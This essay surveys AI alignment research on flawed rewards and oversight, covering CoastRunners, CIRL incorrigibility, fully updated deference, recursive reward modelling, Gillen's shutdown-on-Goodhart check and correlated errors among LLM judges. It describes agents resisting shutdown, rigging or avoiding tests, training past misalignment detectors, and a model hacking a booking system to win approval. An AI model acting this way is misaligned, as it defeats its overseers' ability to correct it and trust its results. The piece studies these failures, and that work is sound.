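Inverse reward design could go badly wrong on CoastRunners. Suppose the designers could have rewarded either the game score or the finishing time, and the agent starts out 95 percent sure that they want a race. It values the behaviour they want at 1 and the alternative at 0, with β set to 5. If somebody gives the agent the course as the designers imagined it, with no profitable lagoon, both rewards lead to finishing the race. The designers' choice of the score is then no evidence either way, so the agent remains 95 percent sure that they want a race.

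Now suppose somebody tells the agent that the designers had the actual course in mind. On that course, rewarding the score leads to circling. The rule assumes that designers rarely choose rewards that produce behaviour they don't want, so the agent infers that they probably wanted circling, and its confidence that they wanted it to race falls to about 11 percent. The calculation is correct, but one bad input has made the agent confidently wrong. Somebody could easily make this mistake, because the agent trained on the actual course.

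Other parts of the method depend on human choices. The candidate rewards have to include one close to the true reward. Worst-case planning needs a reference point for measuring losses, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the choice of point made a substantial difference. Their model of designer error is also simple and leaves systematic mistakes to future work, although a designer who overlooks the lagoon once will probably overlook it again.

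*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove an agent's incentive to accept shutdown. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a safe action is always worth 1 to the person. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which, so the action is worth either 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a sign error makes the agent value the risky action at 2 + 52θ instead.

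The faulty agent values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. In the 5 percent of cases where the agent is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50, which reduces the expected payoff by 2.5. Since the payoff is never more than 2, the expected payoff is negative. Adding a shutdown option does not help, because the faulty agent still expects to do better by continuing. More evidence about θ does not help either. If the agent learns that θ is 1, it favors the risky action more strongly, and the person loses 50.

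The theorems about deference don't cover this case because they assume that the agent's beliefs follow correctly from the evidence. Carey finds that hard-coding the agent to obey shutdown orders, whatever it believes, can restore a positive expected value of 0.9. This works only if the agent cannot avoid the situation where the shutdown button is available, and a faulty agent has a reason to avoid it.

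Carey also examines a safeguard meant to detect this kind of fault. The agent follows a person's orders for a fixed number of steps, then checks whether its model would have predicted them. If the predictions are accurate, it starts acting on its own. Otherwise, it defers to the person from then on. But suppose the agent mistakenly treats a good action and a bad action as the same, and always performs the bad one when it acts alone. During the test, it records every choice the person makes as this one action, so its predictions are perfect. It passes the check and performs the bad action indefinitely. The check fails to detect the error because it classifies the person's choices in the same faulty way as the model it is supposed to test.

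### Fully updated deference

Even if the code has no errors, an agent that defers because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned enough, a problem called fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to the research programme of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. Its example is an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but is not sure which colour that is. The AI has a reason to listen to people about the colour, but if the only objectives it considers possible are paperclips of different colours, nothing they say will convince it that they don't want paperclips.

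The more general argument is that an agent defers when a person knows something it doesn't, but it may do better by learning that fact and then acting alone. If the person in the lagoon example is wrong 5 percent of the time, asking is worth 6.35. If the agent could disable its switch, learn for certain which game it was in by watching people play, and then decide, it would expect 7. An agent that expects to learn more later may therefore resist being switched off now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though in their model the person's use of the switch is the only source of information about the objective.

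Making the agent's uncertainty permanent doesn't solve the problem. If the agent believes it can't learn anything about the objective from what people do, it won't learn anything from their attempt to switch it off. It will average over the objectives it still considers possible and act as if it had a fixed objective.

Defenders of the approach can correctly reply that an agent which has learned the right objective no longer needs to defer, but people mainly want an off switch in case the agent has learned the wrong one. Uncertainty can still help. An agent that has a lot left to learn may accept many corrections, and designers could use that time to find mistakes. But uncertainty cannot protect them indefinitely from a learning rule that leads to the wrong objective.

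### Learning at every level

Abram Demski's *Recursive Quantilizers II* describes how the regress arises. Designers who can't write a good policy by hand write a loss function, a formula that scores how bad the system's outputs are, and let training find the policy. When they can't write a good loss function, they have the system learn what people value. That requires a rule for learning values, and if they can't write a good one, they will want the system to learn that rule too. Each step leaves something new to specify, but Demski thinks each one helps, because people can give useful though imperfect guidance at every level.

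He wants a single system that learns at all of these levels, an aim he calls learning normativity. Normativity here means correct behaviour, roughly in the sense of "should". For example, no grammar book, collection of texts or individual speaker defines correct English perfectly, but people learn it from all of them and can often recognise their own mistakes.

Demski sets several criteria for such a system. It should not treat any piece of feedback or any loss function as perfect, and people should be able to say how sure they are of their feedback. As it comes to understand people better, it should be able to reinterpret what they told it earlier, but it should never become able to ignore them. People can't give separate feedback at infinitely many levels, so lessons from one level must carry over to others. People should also be able to criticise how the system reached an answer, and this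 criticism must apply to the whole process, including the part that handles criticism. For example, if a person told the boat's agent not to infer success from a rising score, the correction should change how it detects failure as well as how it steers.

Demski builds his proposed mechanism from quantilisers, like the one Everitt and colleagues analysed. His version starts with a range of options that people consider mostly safe, ranks them by a value function, and picks at random from the top fraction q. The options are question-answering systems, each of which can answer ordinary questions and also propose a way to judge other question-answering systems and a safe range from which to choose them.

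The process works as follows:

1. People supply the first safe range and the first way of judging, and a quantiliser uses them to select question-answering systems.
2. Two of the selected systems are drawn at random. One provides a new way of judging and the other a new safe range.
3. A quantiliser uses these to select the next set of systems.
4. The process repeats until another round makes no difference.

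One compact system has to answer questions at every level, so feedback on one kind of judgment also affects the parts it uses for other kinds. No system judges itself, but all descend from the starting point people supplied.

Demski says his first version failed two of his own criteria. It had no way to reinterpret feedback. It also judged the starting systems only by their later results, so a bad one could pass on a subtle flaw and disappear before anyone noticed. The revised version applies all human feedback quite literally in the first round, so a system that people have explicitly ruled out should not survive that round. Later rounds can interpret the feedback more intelligently.

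Demski still doubts that quantilisers are the right tool. If a random choice from the safe range has probability c of causing a catastrophe, then a random choice from the top fraction q of that range has a probability of at most c/q of causing one. With c at 0.01 percent and q at 1 percent, the limit is 1 percent. But if the next round starts with that 1 percent risk and again chooses from the top 1 percent, the limit is 100 percent, which guarantees nothing. Demski hopes that each round might improve the detection of catastrophes enough to keep the total risk small, but he has no proof that it would.

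Random errors could also build up. If one round selects a poor way of judging, the next round will use it to select worse systems, and nothing in the quantiliser corrects this. In the version Demski thinks might be practical, people add feedback as the rounds proceed. He warns that a partly improved system "can easily stop listening to human feedback" when it is sure that people are mistaken, which is much the same failure as fully updated deference. Restarting with all the feedback collected so far would help, but doing so every time would take too many resources.

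### Whether feedback one level up is enough

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubts that people can give good feedback at high levels, because when they think abstractly about how a system should learn, they often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. He also suspects that a good enough method one level up would be sufficient, so a system that has learned a reasonable idea of being helpful, or of accepting correction, may not need to learn at every level above that. Even the simple assumption that people usually, but not always, choose the better option has worked well for learning from their preferences.

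In the discussion below *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski answers that his system must be able to use feedback at any level but doesn't need it at every level. Advice such as "check whether you are manipulating the person" applies at every level. He also expects any fixed way of interpreting people to fail in a sufficiently capable system. For instance, assuming that people usually choose the better option leads to wrong conclusions wherever most people make the same mistake.

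Shah does not think a method has to work at every level of capability. He prefers to notice when a method stops working, fix it and continue, perhaps by restricting the system to a list of approved situations that grows over time. Demski worries that developers may misjudge how capable a system is and so trust safeguards that it has outgrown. He also thinks his own proposal might become useful at one stage of the gradual progress Shah describes.

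Shah's approach seems more practical, and he is probably right that designers do not need infinitely many levels. But it depends on developers noticing when a method fails. If they rely on the system's own failure detector, or on the human ratings it was trained on, they may notice too late. Demski's approach of learning at every level reduces the dependence on any one rule, but it still begins with ranges and judgments that people chose. These do not need to be perfect if imperfect starting points tend to improve, but Demski has not shown that they do.

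John Wentworth proposes starting instead from a communication prior. The system assumes that someone chose a message because they thought it would lead the system to the right conclusion. In a guessing game, for example, "blue" could be a hint for either "sky and sapphire" or "sky and water". A player who meant the second pair would probably have said "weather", so the first is more likely. The system could even treat its own source code as a message from its programmers, and so recognise a bug as something they did not mean.

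People do not choose their messages perfectly, so the system needs a rough model of how they communicate. Demski objects that hard-coding such a model would prevent the system from ever improving on it. Wentworth answers that the model only needs to be good enough for the system to correct its remaining errors, and that a better model lets the system tolerate more mistakes, so the starting point matters here too.

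### Recursive reward modelling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, try to make the problem smaller at each step. In reward modelling, a person gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, a separate model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains on the predictions. The approach assumes that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues admit exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer can be as hard as finding it. They think the assumption holds again if the person also asks for an explanation, because checking an explanation is usually easier than producing one.

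When a task is too complex for a person to judge unaided, agents trained earlier in the same way can help. For example, a person training an agent to repair a large program might use one helper to look for security holes and another to summarise the test results. The person would train each helper on a narrower task that is easier to judge, if necessary with the help of still simpler agents. The regress would then end in tasks that people can judge unaided. Leike and colleagues present this as a research direction and do not claim it is guaranteed to work.

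It would fail if breaking up the task did not make judging easier, for instance because a flaw was visible only in the whole. Errors could also accumulate. If each of ten levels works correctly 95 percent of the time when the level below it does, and nothing corrects the failures, the whole chain works only about 60 percent of the time. If the helpers all learned from people with the same blind spot, adding more helpers would not remove it. Even where judging is easier at first, training might teach the agent to make its mistakes harder to see.

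There is some evidence for this last possibility. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024), who co-wrote both Hadfield-Menell papers, describes an experiment by researchers at Berkeley, Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained a model on human feedback for a task whose true reward they knew. After training, human evaluators rated the model more highly even though it performed worse, apparently because its outputs had become harder to evaluate. As Dragan describes it, the experiment tested human judgment rather than a chain of helpers, so it does not refute recursive reward modelling. But it does show that developers cannot assume a model's outputs will be as easy to judge after training as they were before.

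Dragan imagines a model that is asked to book a table at a full restaurant. It hacks the booking system, puts the user's name on another customer's reservation, and gets a thumbs up. A helper that inspected the booking records could catch this, provided its own training rewarded it for reporting such things.

Language models have made part of the original problem easier. Ten years ago, Dragan worried that a robot told to clean a room would not know that it should leave a house of cards standing. A language model now knows this, but developers still lack a reliable way to turn that knowledge into a training objective. Asking the model what people want is promising, but in her 2024 example the answer depended on how she asked. She asked whether the model would make people think they were happy if that were easier than improving their lives. It said no when she asked for an explanation and yes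 when she asked only for a yes or no. Newer models may answer more consistently, but that would not guarantee that they act on their answers.

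## Theory: checks kept out of the optimisation

A designer who cannot write a good reward may still know more about the intended result than an agent needs to plan. The designer can give the agent part of that knowledge to optimise for and keep back the rest to test the plan. Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher formerly at MIRI, proposed this in *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, a post from 22 January 2025. He published it partly because he thought it probably had fatal flaws that readers could find.

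The idea comes from how engineers detect overfitting. They hold back some of their data as a validation set and test the trained model on it. A good score there is informative because the model was not optimised for it.

### Splitting the goal

A dataset usually has enough examples to set some aside, but a goal is often one short statement. Gillen therefore asks designers to over-specify the goal. They describe the outcome, its later consequences and the kind of plan that should lead to the outcome, until parts of the description are redundant. Then they divide the description into a target goal, which the planner optimises, and a validation goal, which it does not.

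In his simplest example, the target goal is that the user has hot coffee on the desk in five minutes. The validation goal includes these conditions:

- The building's use of energy, water and gas stays within normal bounds.
- The plan causes no loud noises in the house.
- The number of people in the house stays the same, and so does the number expected to visit over the next week.
- People nearby spend about as much money as usual.
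- No information that somebody could act on leaves the building.
- The plan uses the kettle in the kitchen and the coffee grounds in the cupboard.

Suppose the planner decides that the surest way to meet the deadline is to phone every café in the area and offer each one a thousand pounds for a cup. This plan achieves the target goal but fails the conditions on money and information. To set those conditions, the designers only needed to know some things that are true when coffee is made normally, and did not have to foresee the phone calls. In the same way, the designers of CoastRunners could have made the score the target and held back, as a check, the condition that the boat crosses the finish line. The plan to circle in the lagoon would have failed that check even if nobody had noticed the lagoon.

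The method assumes that designers can express these conditions in terms of the agent's world model, which predicts what a plan will do, and Gillen sets aside the difficulty of doing so.

One commenter objected that the check would also block good solutions that nobody expected. The commenter argued that a clever solution and an exploit have the same structure, and that people call a solution clever when they like the result. Gillen answered that an exploit depends on a difference between the specification and what people want, so information about what they want can expose it. If the validation goal contains only things people want, it does not block good plans.

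This answer works for some of the coffee conditions. The user probably wants a quiet house but has no reason to care about the kettle, and a plan that used a coffee machine in the next room would fail needlessly. When the commenter drew this distinction, Gillen agreed that his post may have relied too much on conditions that merely describe the expected solution. But removing those conditions would probably let more exploits through.

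The same commenter wanted a failed check to have consequences for whoever wrote the target goal, and quoted Richard Feynman's 1986 account of how engineers tested the space shuttle's software. An independent group tested the finished program as a customer would. The engineers treated any error found at that stage as very serious and studied its origin. They had found only about six such errors.

### An agent that wants the check

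Gillen thinks the main flaw of this method is that a planner may know about the validation goal and could then look for a plan that gets past the check. He therefore builds the check into the agent's goal. If g is the target goal, the agent's whole goal becomes what he calls a fact-conditional goal, "pursue g if g is correctly specified, otherwise shut down".

Let q be the validation goal, and let h be the claim that g is correctly specified. The agent then proceeds as follows:

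1. It does not know whether h is true, and the right plan depends on it, so it begins by finding out.
2. It works out what plan the planner would produce if it optimised for g alone.
3. It uses its world model to predict whether that plan would also satisfy q.
4. If the plan would satisfy q, the agent pursues g. If not, it shuts down.

This works only if the agent has no incentive to rig the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent gives h a 50 percent chance of being true. It values achieving g at 10 if h is true, shutting down at 6 if h is false, and the wrong choice in either case at 0. An accurate test then has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. Rigging the test to pass has an expected value of only 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, because the agent would pursue g even when h is false, so it runs the test honestly.

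But if the designers define h as "the test came out positive", the agent can make h true by rigging the test, and rigging is worth 10. So h has to be a fact that the test reveals and the agent cannot change. Gillen suggests the agent should treat h like a truth of logic or a past event. He admits that building such a belief into an advanced AI's world model could be very difficult.

As a fallback, he would have the agent value shutdown more than g. If shutdown is worth 12 in the example, an agent that can change h will rig the test to fail, then shut down. One commenter joked that such an agent might make copies of itself to shut them down too. The joke points to a real problem, because a strong desire for shutdown is another objective that someone has to specify correctly.

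The scheme also depends on what the planner knows in step 2. If it knows that its plan will be checked, it has a reason to produce a plan that passes, since the agent will pursue g only if the plan passes. Gillen wants the planner to believe that the agent will carry out the plan immediately. He calls this assumption "load bearing" but reasonable, because game-playing programs routinely simulate opponents without those opponents learning about their situation.

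Another commenter suggested having the planner plan for an imaginary copy of the world in which the AI's code contains no check. The commenter noted that a plan might involve editing the AI's source code at a certain place, and that the same keystrokes in the real world might delete part of the check. Gillen replied that he was not sure how the suggestion differed from his own. In either version, the designers must understand the AI well enough to control what its planner believes. A large language model is not divided into a planner and a world model, so it is unclear how a developer would hide the check from it.

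### Whether the goal is a coherent preference

A further objection is that an agent with coherent preferences would always want to influence the test. To be useful, the agent must prefer some plan A+ to another plan A. If its preferences are transitive and complete (meaning it can compare any two outcomes), it cannot be indifferent between shutdown and both plans. If it is indifferent between shutdown and A, it prefers A+ to shutdown and may try to help A+ pass the test. If it is indifferent between shutdown and A+, it prefers shutdown to A and may try to make A fail.

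The argument has some support in decision theory. Thornley, who designs agents that accept shutdown, cites two theorems showing that, under seemingly innocuous conditions, agents will usually have a preference about when they are shut down. The commenter would therefore give the agent incomplete preferences, so that it has no preference about whether its plan passes.

Gillen answers that the objection leaves h out of the description of the outcomes. A patient may strongly prefer a negative result on a medical test but won't tamper with the test, because they need the result to decide what to do next. The agent can likewise prefer that h is true without interfering. The numerical example supports him, because the agent has complete and transitive preferences and would rather achieve g for 10 than shut down for 6, but it still loses by rigging the test.

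The commenter was not persuaded by the analogy and objected that a patient values the truth because they want to be healthy, while an agent might value the truth about its plan only if it already wanted what people want. This objection fails for an agent that fully has the fact-conditional goal, because that goal makes the truth about h useful. But it does apply to an agent that has only partly acquired the goal through training, and the proposal doesn't say how to train an agent to have it.

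### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that help state what the scheme requires. It studies agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. In the paper, a learning process assigns probabilities to reward functions after each possible history of actions and observations.

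The process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on the environment, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but not change it. Formally, the probability of a reward function R after a given history must equal

Σ P(R | environment) × P(environment | history),

summed over the possible environments. The process is unriggable if the agent cannot change what it expects to learn. Averaged over everything it might observe, the learned reward function must be the same for every policy.

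Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. Whether the process has these properties depends on what the child believes about the parents:

- If they always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one only reveals a fact.
- If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask.
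- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. Both parents offer the same odds, but when they disagree, the child's choice of parent still decides the career.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the converse holds in a limited sense. For any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of environments gives the same expected reward function after every history. The agent behaves the same way under both, so this equivalence does not make an unriggable process safe. In the child's case, the equivalent process uses rewards that no parent would recognise, such as one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

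An agent can still exploit an unriggable process, as a chess example shows. A coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward still has a 50 percent chance, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing deliberately is much easier than winning.

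Gillen's scheme therefore needs h to be uninfluenceable. If the test were only unriggable, the agent could not raise its chance of passing, but it might still swap the meanings of "pass" and "fail". If each result had a 50 percent chance, the swap would leave the odds unchanged, but the agent would then pursue g exactly when g was flawed. It might gain from this because a flawed goal is often easier to satisfy.

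Armstrong and colleagues tested the child example in a small gridworld where each step reduces the reward by 0.1. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent with the riggable learning process avoided asking either of them. It stayed undecided between the two rewards and went directly to the money, an outcome it valued at 4.9. Its score under the correct reward was -0.1, compared with 0.9 for an agent with an uninfluenceable process. An agent that expects a test to point it to a less rewarding goal can therefore do better by its own standard if it avoids the test.

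Their remedy is to make the reward depend on a counterfactual. An agent that maximises whatever reward somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself, but it gains nothing by doing so if it instead maximises what somebody would have written had it never been switched on. Step 2 of Gillen's scheme is similar because it depends on what the planner would produce under other circumstances. Armstrong and colleagues warn, however, that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Designers would therefore have to settle h in advance, when they know least about how the agent will behave.

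### Testing more than once

Even a good check misses some bad plans, so designers may want to add a second. The second check helps less the more often it misses the same plans as the first. If each check misses 10 percent of bad plans, the chance that both miss a given bad plan is 10 percent times the chance that the second misses it when the first has.

But repeated attempts raise the chance that a bad plan passes. If designers rework the goal every time a plan fails, and ten independent bad plans each face a single check that misses 10 percent of bad plans, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. The table combines the two calculations.

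| How the two checks fail | Both miss one bad plan | At least one of ten bad plans passes both |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1% | 10% |
| Half of their misses are the same | 5% | 40% |
| All of their misses are the same | 10% | 65% |

Gillen acknowledges that reworking the goal until a plan passes is effectively training on the validation set. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 post, shows that training against a test is worse than using it only to check trained AIs. In its example, 10 percent of the AIs trained from a list of ideas are aligned, meaning they pursue what their developers intend. A test passes 90 percent of the aligned AIs and 10 percent of the others. If developers train against the test, an AI that passes is probably still only 10 percent likely to be aligned, because training teaches misaligned AIs to get round the test. If they keep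 the test until the end, discard each AI that fails and try another idea at random, an AI that passes is 50 percent likely to be aligned.

The 65 percent in the table is therefore not the chance that a plan that passed is bad, which also depends on how many good plans were among the attempts. A commenter on the post pointed out that the attempts may not be independent, since alignment could be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do.

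Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that half of the ideas work and an 80 percent chance that none do, which keeps the average at 10 percent. An AI that passes on the first attempt is still 50 percent likely to be aligned. But if the developers will keep trying until one passes, their chance of ending up with an aligned AI is only 18 percent. If the first pass comes on the tenth attempt, that AI is less than 1 percent likely to be aligned, because nine failures are strong evidence that none of the ideas work. Developers who report that a system passed should therefore also report how many earlier versions failed.

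Designers also learn from each failure. If they change only the part of the goal that the check flagged, the next plan is no longer a random draw. The post acknowledges that engineers usually use earlier validation scores to choose their next attempt, and can overfit to the validation set this way, although in practice this is much less of a problem than training on it directly.

### Whether learned graders fail independently

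The post suggests that a few independent, fairly good detectors could be as useful as one very good detector. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this depends on independence. Ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10 percent of the time if their failures coincide perfectly.

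Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. The three that developers can most easily add to current models are training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and training a strong model on a weaker one's judgments. All three might fail under the same five conditions, one of which is that judging a task is no easier than doing it. The comparison is based on Dung and Mai's assessments rather than measurements, and it covers training methods, not graders.

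Experiments on reward models provide more direct evidence. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained language models against groups of five reward models. In the more varied groups, each reward model was pretrained separately on general text, with its own random starting values and sample of the text. In the other groups, the reward models shared the same pretraining and differed only in their later training on human preferences.

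Both kinds of group did better than single reward models. When the reward models chose the best of many candidate summaries, a separate evaluator preferred the varied group's choices to the original model's summaries 90 percent of the time. The figure was 87.3 percent for the less varied group and 85.3 percent for single reward models.

But some exploits worked on every reward model in the ensemble. One language model learned to write about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8 percent of the answers in the human preference data were lists. Another doubled the length of its summaries, and a third, trained for factual accuracy, left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation had moved the outputs far from the training data, where all the reward models were wrong in the same direction. These were small models by today's standards.

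Guneet Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds the same pattern in language models used as judges. It measured how often nine models made errors on the same items and calculated that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5 percent of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A designer who accepted every answer unless a judge objected would have accepted all 51 mistakes.

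Choosing better models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. The models in both studies were answering questions, not grading, and multiple-choice questions produce some agreement by chance. Still, the results make it hard to assume that two models are independent just because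 different companies built them.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why a designer cannot find errors that all the judges share by comparing their scores. They treat each judge's score as the true quality of a response plus an error. If the true quality were higher by some amount and every judge's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would not change, so a designer cannot tell from the scores which case is real. This is the argument about two worlds with identical rewards, applied to a panel of judges.

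Shared error also limits the use of disagreement as a warning. Suppose each judge's error has a shared part c and an individual part u. Averaging J judges leaves an error with variance Var(c) + Var(u)/J, so adding judges reduces only the second term. Disagreement between the judges depends only on u, so they can agree closely even when c makes them all badly wrong.

Optimisation makes shared errors more harmful, because a search for the highest score tends to find responses the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab prove that if an agent picks the best-scoring of K candidates, the expected overrating has an upper limit that grows with √(log K). Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises this limit by about 70 percent.

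In experiments with small models, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. On a set of mathematics problems, averaging five judges' scores selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single judge, and reduced overrating. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly selected better answers than a plain average.

Separating the evaluator from the agent is not enough if both make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab conclude that designers need evidence of quality from outside the panel, preferably from two sources that work in different ways, such as an exact test of the answer and a judge that did not take part in the selection. In their comparison, the rankings of two outside judges from different model families had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended requests. A designer can settle a disagreement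 about a mathematics problem by checking the answer, but most open-ended requests have no answer key.

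## Experiments with small agents that monitor themselves

In 2026, several researchers built failure detectors into small reinforcement-learning agents. Most used rewards that were correct, or correct on average, so their experiments show more about whether self-monitoring helps an agent at all than about whether it can reveal a flawed reward.

### A confidence output that training ignored

In *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, Xie (2026) trained an agent to survive among predators. The agent lives on a loop 100 units long, with five food sources and two predators that chase it. It can move left, move right or stay still. It gains 1 point for eating and loses 5 when a predator catches it. It also loses points inside a danger zone that sweeps across the loop from time to time.

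Xie added three self-monitoring modules to the agent's network:

- The first outputs a confidence level between 0 and 1. It also predicts the network's next internal state and reports the error as surprise.
- The second predicts the network's internal state five steps ahead.
- The third outputs a "felt duration", which adjusts how much weight the agent gives to later rewards.

In the first design, the agent received most of these outputs alongside its observations. Training pushed the modules toward more accurate predictions but never compared the confidence output with the agent's performance.

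The modules brought no significant benefit over 20 runs with different random seeds, and the confidence output became almost constant, with a median standard deviation of 0.0024 within a run. In a run that Xie examined closely, confidence stayed near 0.47, and surprise did not change when a predator caught the agent. Changing the confidence input by 0.5, half its range, had almost no effect on which actions the agent chose.

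Xie attributes this to the modules computing their outputs from the agent's internal state, which comes from its observations. The outputs therefore gave the agent nothing that it could not already get more directly. Training did not push the agent to use the confidence output, so it did not push that output to track anything. The same would happen to a "stuck" flag that has no consequences.

In a second design, Xie used the outputs to influence the agent's decisions. Low confidence made the agent explore more, high surprise made parts of the network exchange information, and the five-step forecast fed into the final choice of action. Xie tested this in a harder version of the world, where predators changed speed, observations were noisy and 30 percent of the food was poisonous but looked normal. The table shows the results after 50,000 steps.

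| Agent | Food items eaten per death |
|---|---|
| No self-monitoring | 1.03 |
| Modules added as extra inputs | 0.90 |
| Modules built into decisions | 1.08 |
| Larger network without modules | 1.18 |

The built-in design beat the first design in 13 of the 20 runs, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). It was not significantly better than having no self-monitoring (p = 0.67), and the larger network had the highest average. The built-in design also gave the last part of the network twice as many inputs, so the extra capacity may explain the improvement. The agent scored 1.04 when Xie built in only the forecast and 0.96 with only the confidence output.

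Building a detector into the agent's decisions ensures that it affects training, but a flawed reward can then shape the detector's output, as with the boat's restart flag. Xie's forecast partly avoids this, because training the policy does not adjust the forecasting module through the connection between them. But the module predicts the agent's own internal state, and even accurate predictions of that state would not show that the boat is wrong to circle.

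### Trust based on prediction errors

A designer can also compute the detector's output with a fixed rule, so that training cannot adjust the rule itself. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule to control how fast an agent learns. The paper uses "self-doubt" to mean a falling estimate of how reliable the learning process is.

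The rule uses the errors in the agent's value estimates. The standard formula for such an error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward just received, V(s) and V(s′) are the value estimates for the current and the next situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The error is positive when things turn out better than predicted and negative when they turn out worse. In each round of training, the rule works as follows:

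1. It computes the variance of the recent errors and compares it with a moving average of earlier variances.
2. If the variance is below the average, it raises a trust score by 0.02. Otherwise it lowers the score by 0.05. The score always stays between 0 and 1.
3. It uses the trust score to set the learning rate, so that low trust leads to smaller updates.

Trust therefore depends on whether the errors are becoming steadier, and it falls faster than it recovers. Trust grows over time only if the variance of the errors is below its average in more than about 71 percent of rounds.

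Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that learns to run. To corrupt the rewards, they added a random number between −10 and 10 to each one with a probability of one half. A run counted as a late failure if its return was still below zero at the end. They trained each version five times.

| Version | Average final return | Late failures |
|---|---|---|
| No trust score | −6 | 4 of 5 |
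| Learning rate adapted to recent gradients | 30 | 2 of 5 |
| Trust can fall but not recover | −44 | 3 of 5 |
| Trust can fall and recover | 62 | 1 of 5 |

A second comparison was less favourable to the trust score. Under noise of constant strength, agents without it averaged 127 and agents with it averaged 89. When the share of corrupted rewards rose from 20 to 60 percent during training, agents without it averaged 19 and agents with it averaged 21, and the trust score reduced late failures from two runs to one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method mainly protects against collapse and may reduce performance somewhat when learning is already stable. Their results fit this conclusion, but each version had only five runs, so a single run can account for much of the difference.

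### A reward that is wrong but consistent

The added noise averages zero, so the agents' reward was still right on average. The CoastRunners score, by contrast, is consistent but rewards the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues did not test this kind of flaw, but the formula for δ shows how their rule would respond.

Suppose every reward changes sign, so that the agent gains points for what its designers least want. If the policy stays the same, an accurate value estimate also changes sign, and so does every error, which leaves the variance of the errors unchanged. Each error includes the reward itself, and the agent learned its predictions from earlier rewards. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe their signal as depending only on the agent's internal predictions, and therefore as usable when the reward is unreliable.

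The rule may even favour the lagoon. Suppose, with invented numbers, a stretch of racing earns either 5 or 15 points, depending on what the other boats do. If the agent predicts 10, its errors are 5 or −5, with a variance of 25. Circling for the same time always earns 12 points. When the agent first finds the lagoon, the unexpected points may make its errors more variable and lower the trust score. But it soon learns to predict 12, and its errors shrink to zero. The variance is then below its moving average, so trust rises by 0.02 per round, from 0.5 to 1 in 25 rounds.

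The brief drop in trust might look like a warning, but discovering a faster way around the course could cause the same drop. Once the agent has adapted, a detector that relies on unstable errors gives these results:

| | Steady reward | Noisy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward is right on average | High trust, correctly | Low trust, although the target is right |
| Reward is wrong on average | High trust, wrongly | Low trust, but only because of the noise |

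Such a detector can still be useful. A faulty sensor often produces erratic readings, and slowing learning until they settle may prevent damage. The detector would not help with a scoring rule that makes the same mistake every time.

### Noisy feedback and biased feedback

A second paper by four of the same researchers, *Learning to Trust Experience* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes feedback that is noisy but unbiased from feedback that is biased but has little noise. Noisy feedback slows learning but still supports correct beliefs, while biased feedback can make a learner settle confidently on wrong ones. The researchers argue that an agent cannot use individual rewards or errors to tell the two apart, so they look for evidence in how its policy changes over a longer period.

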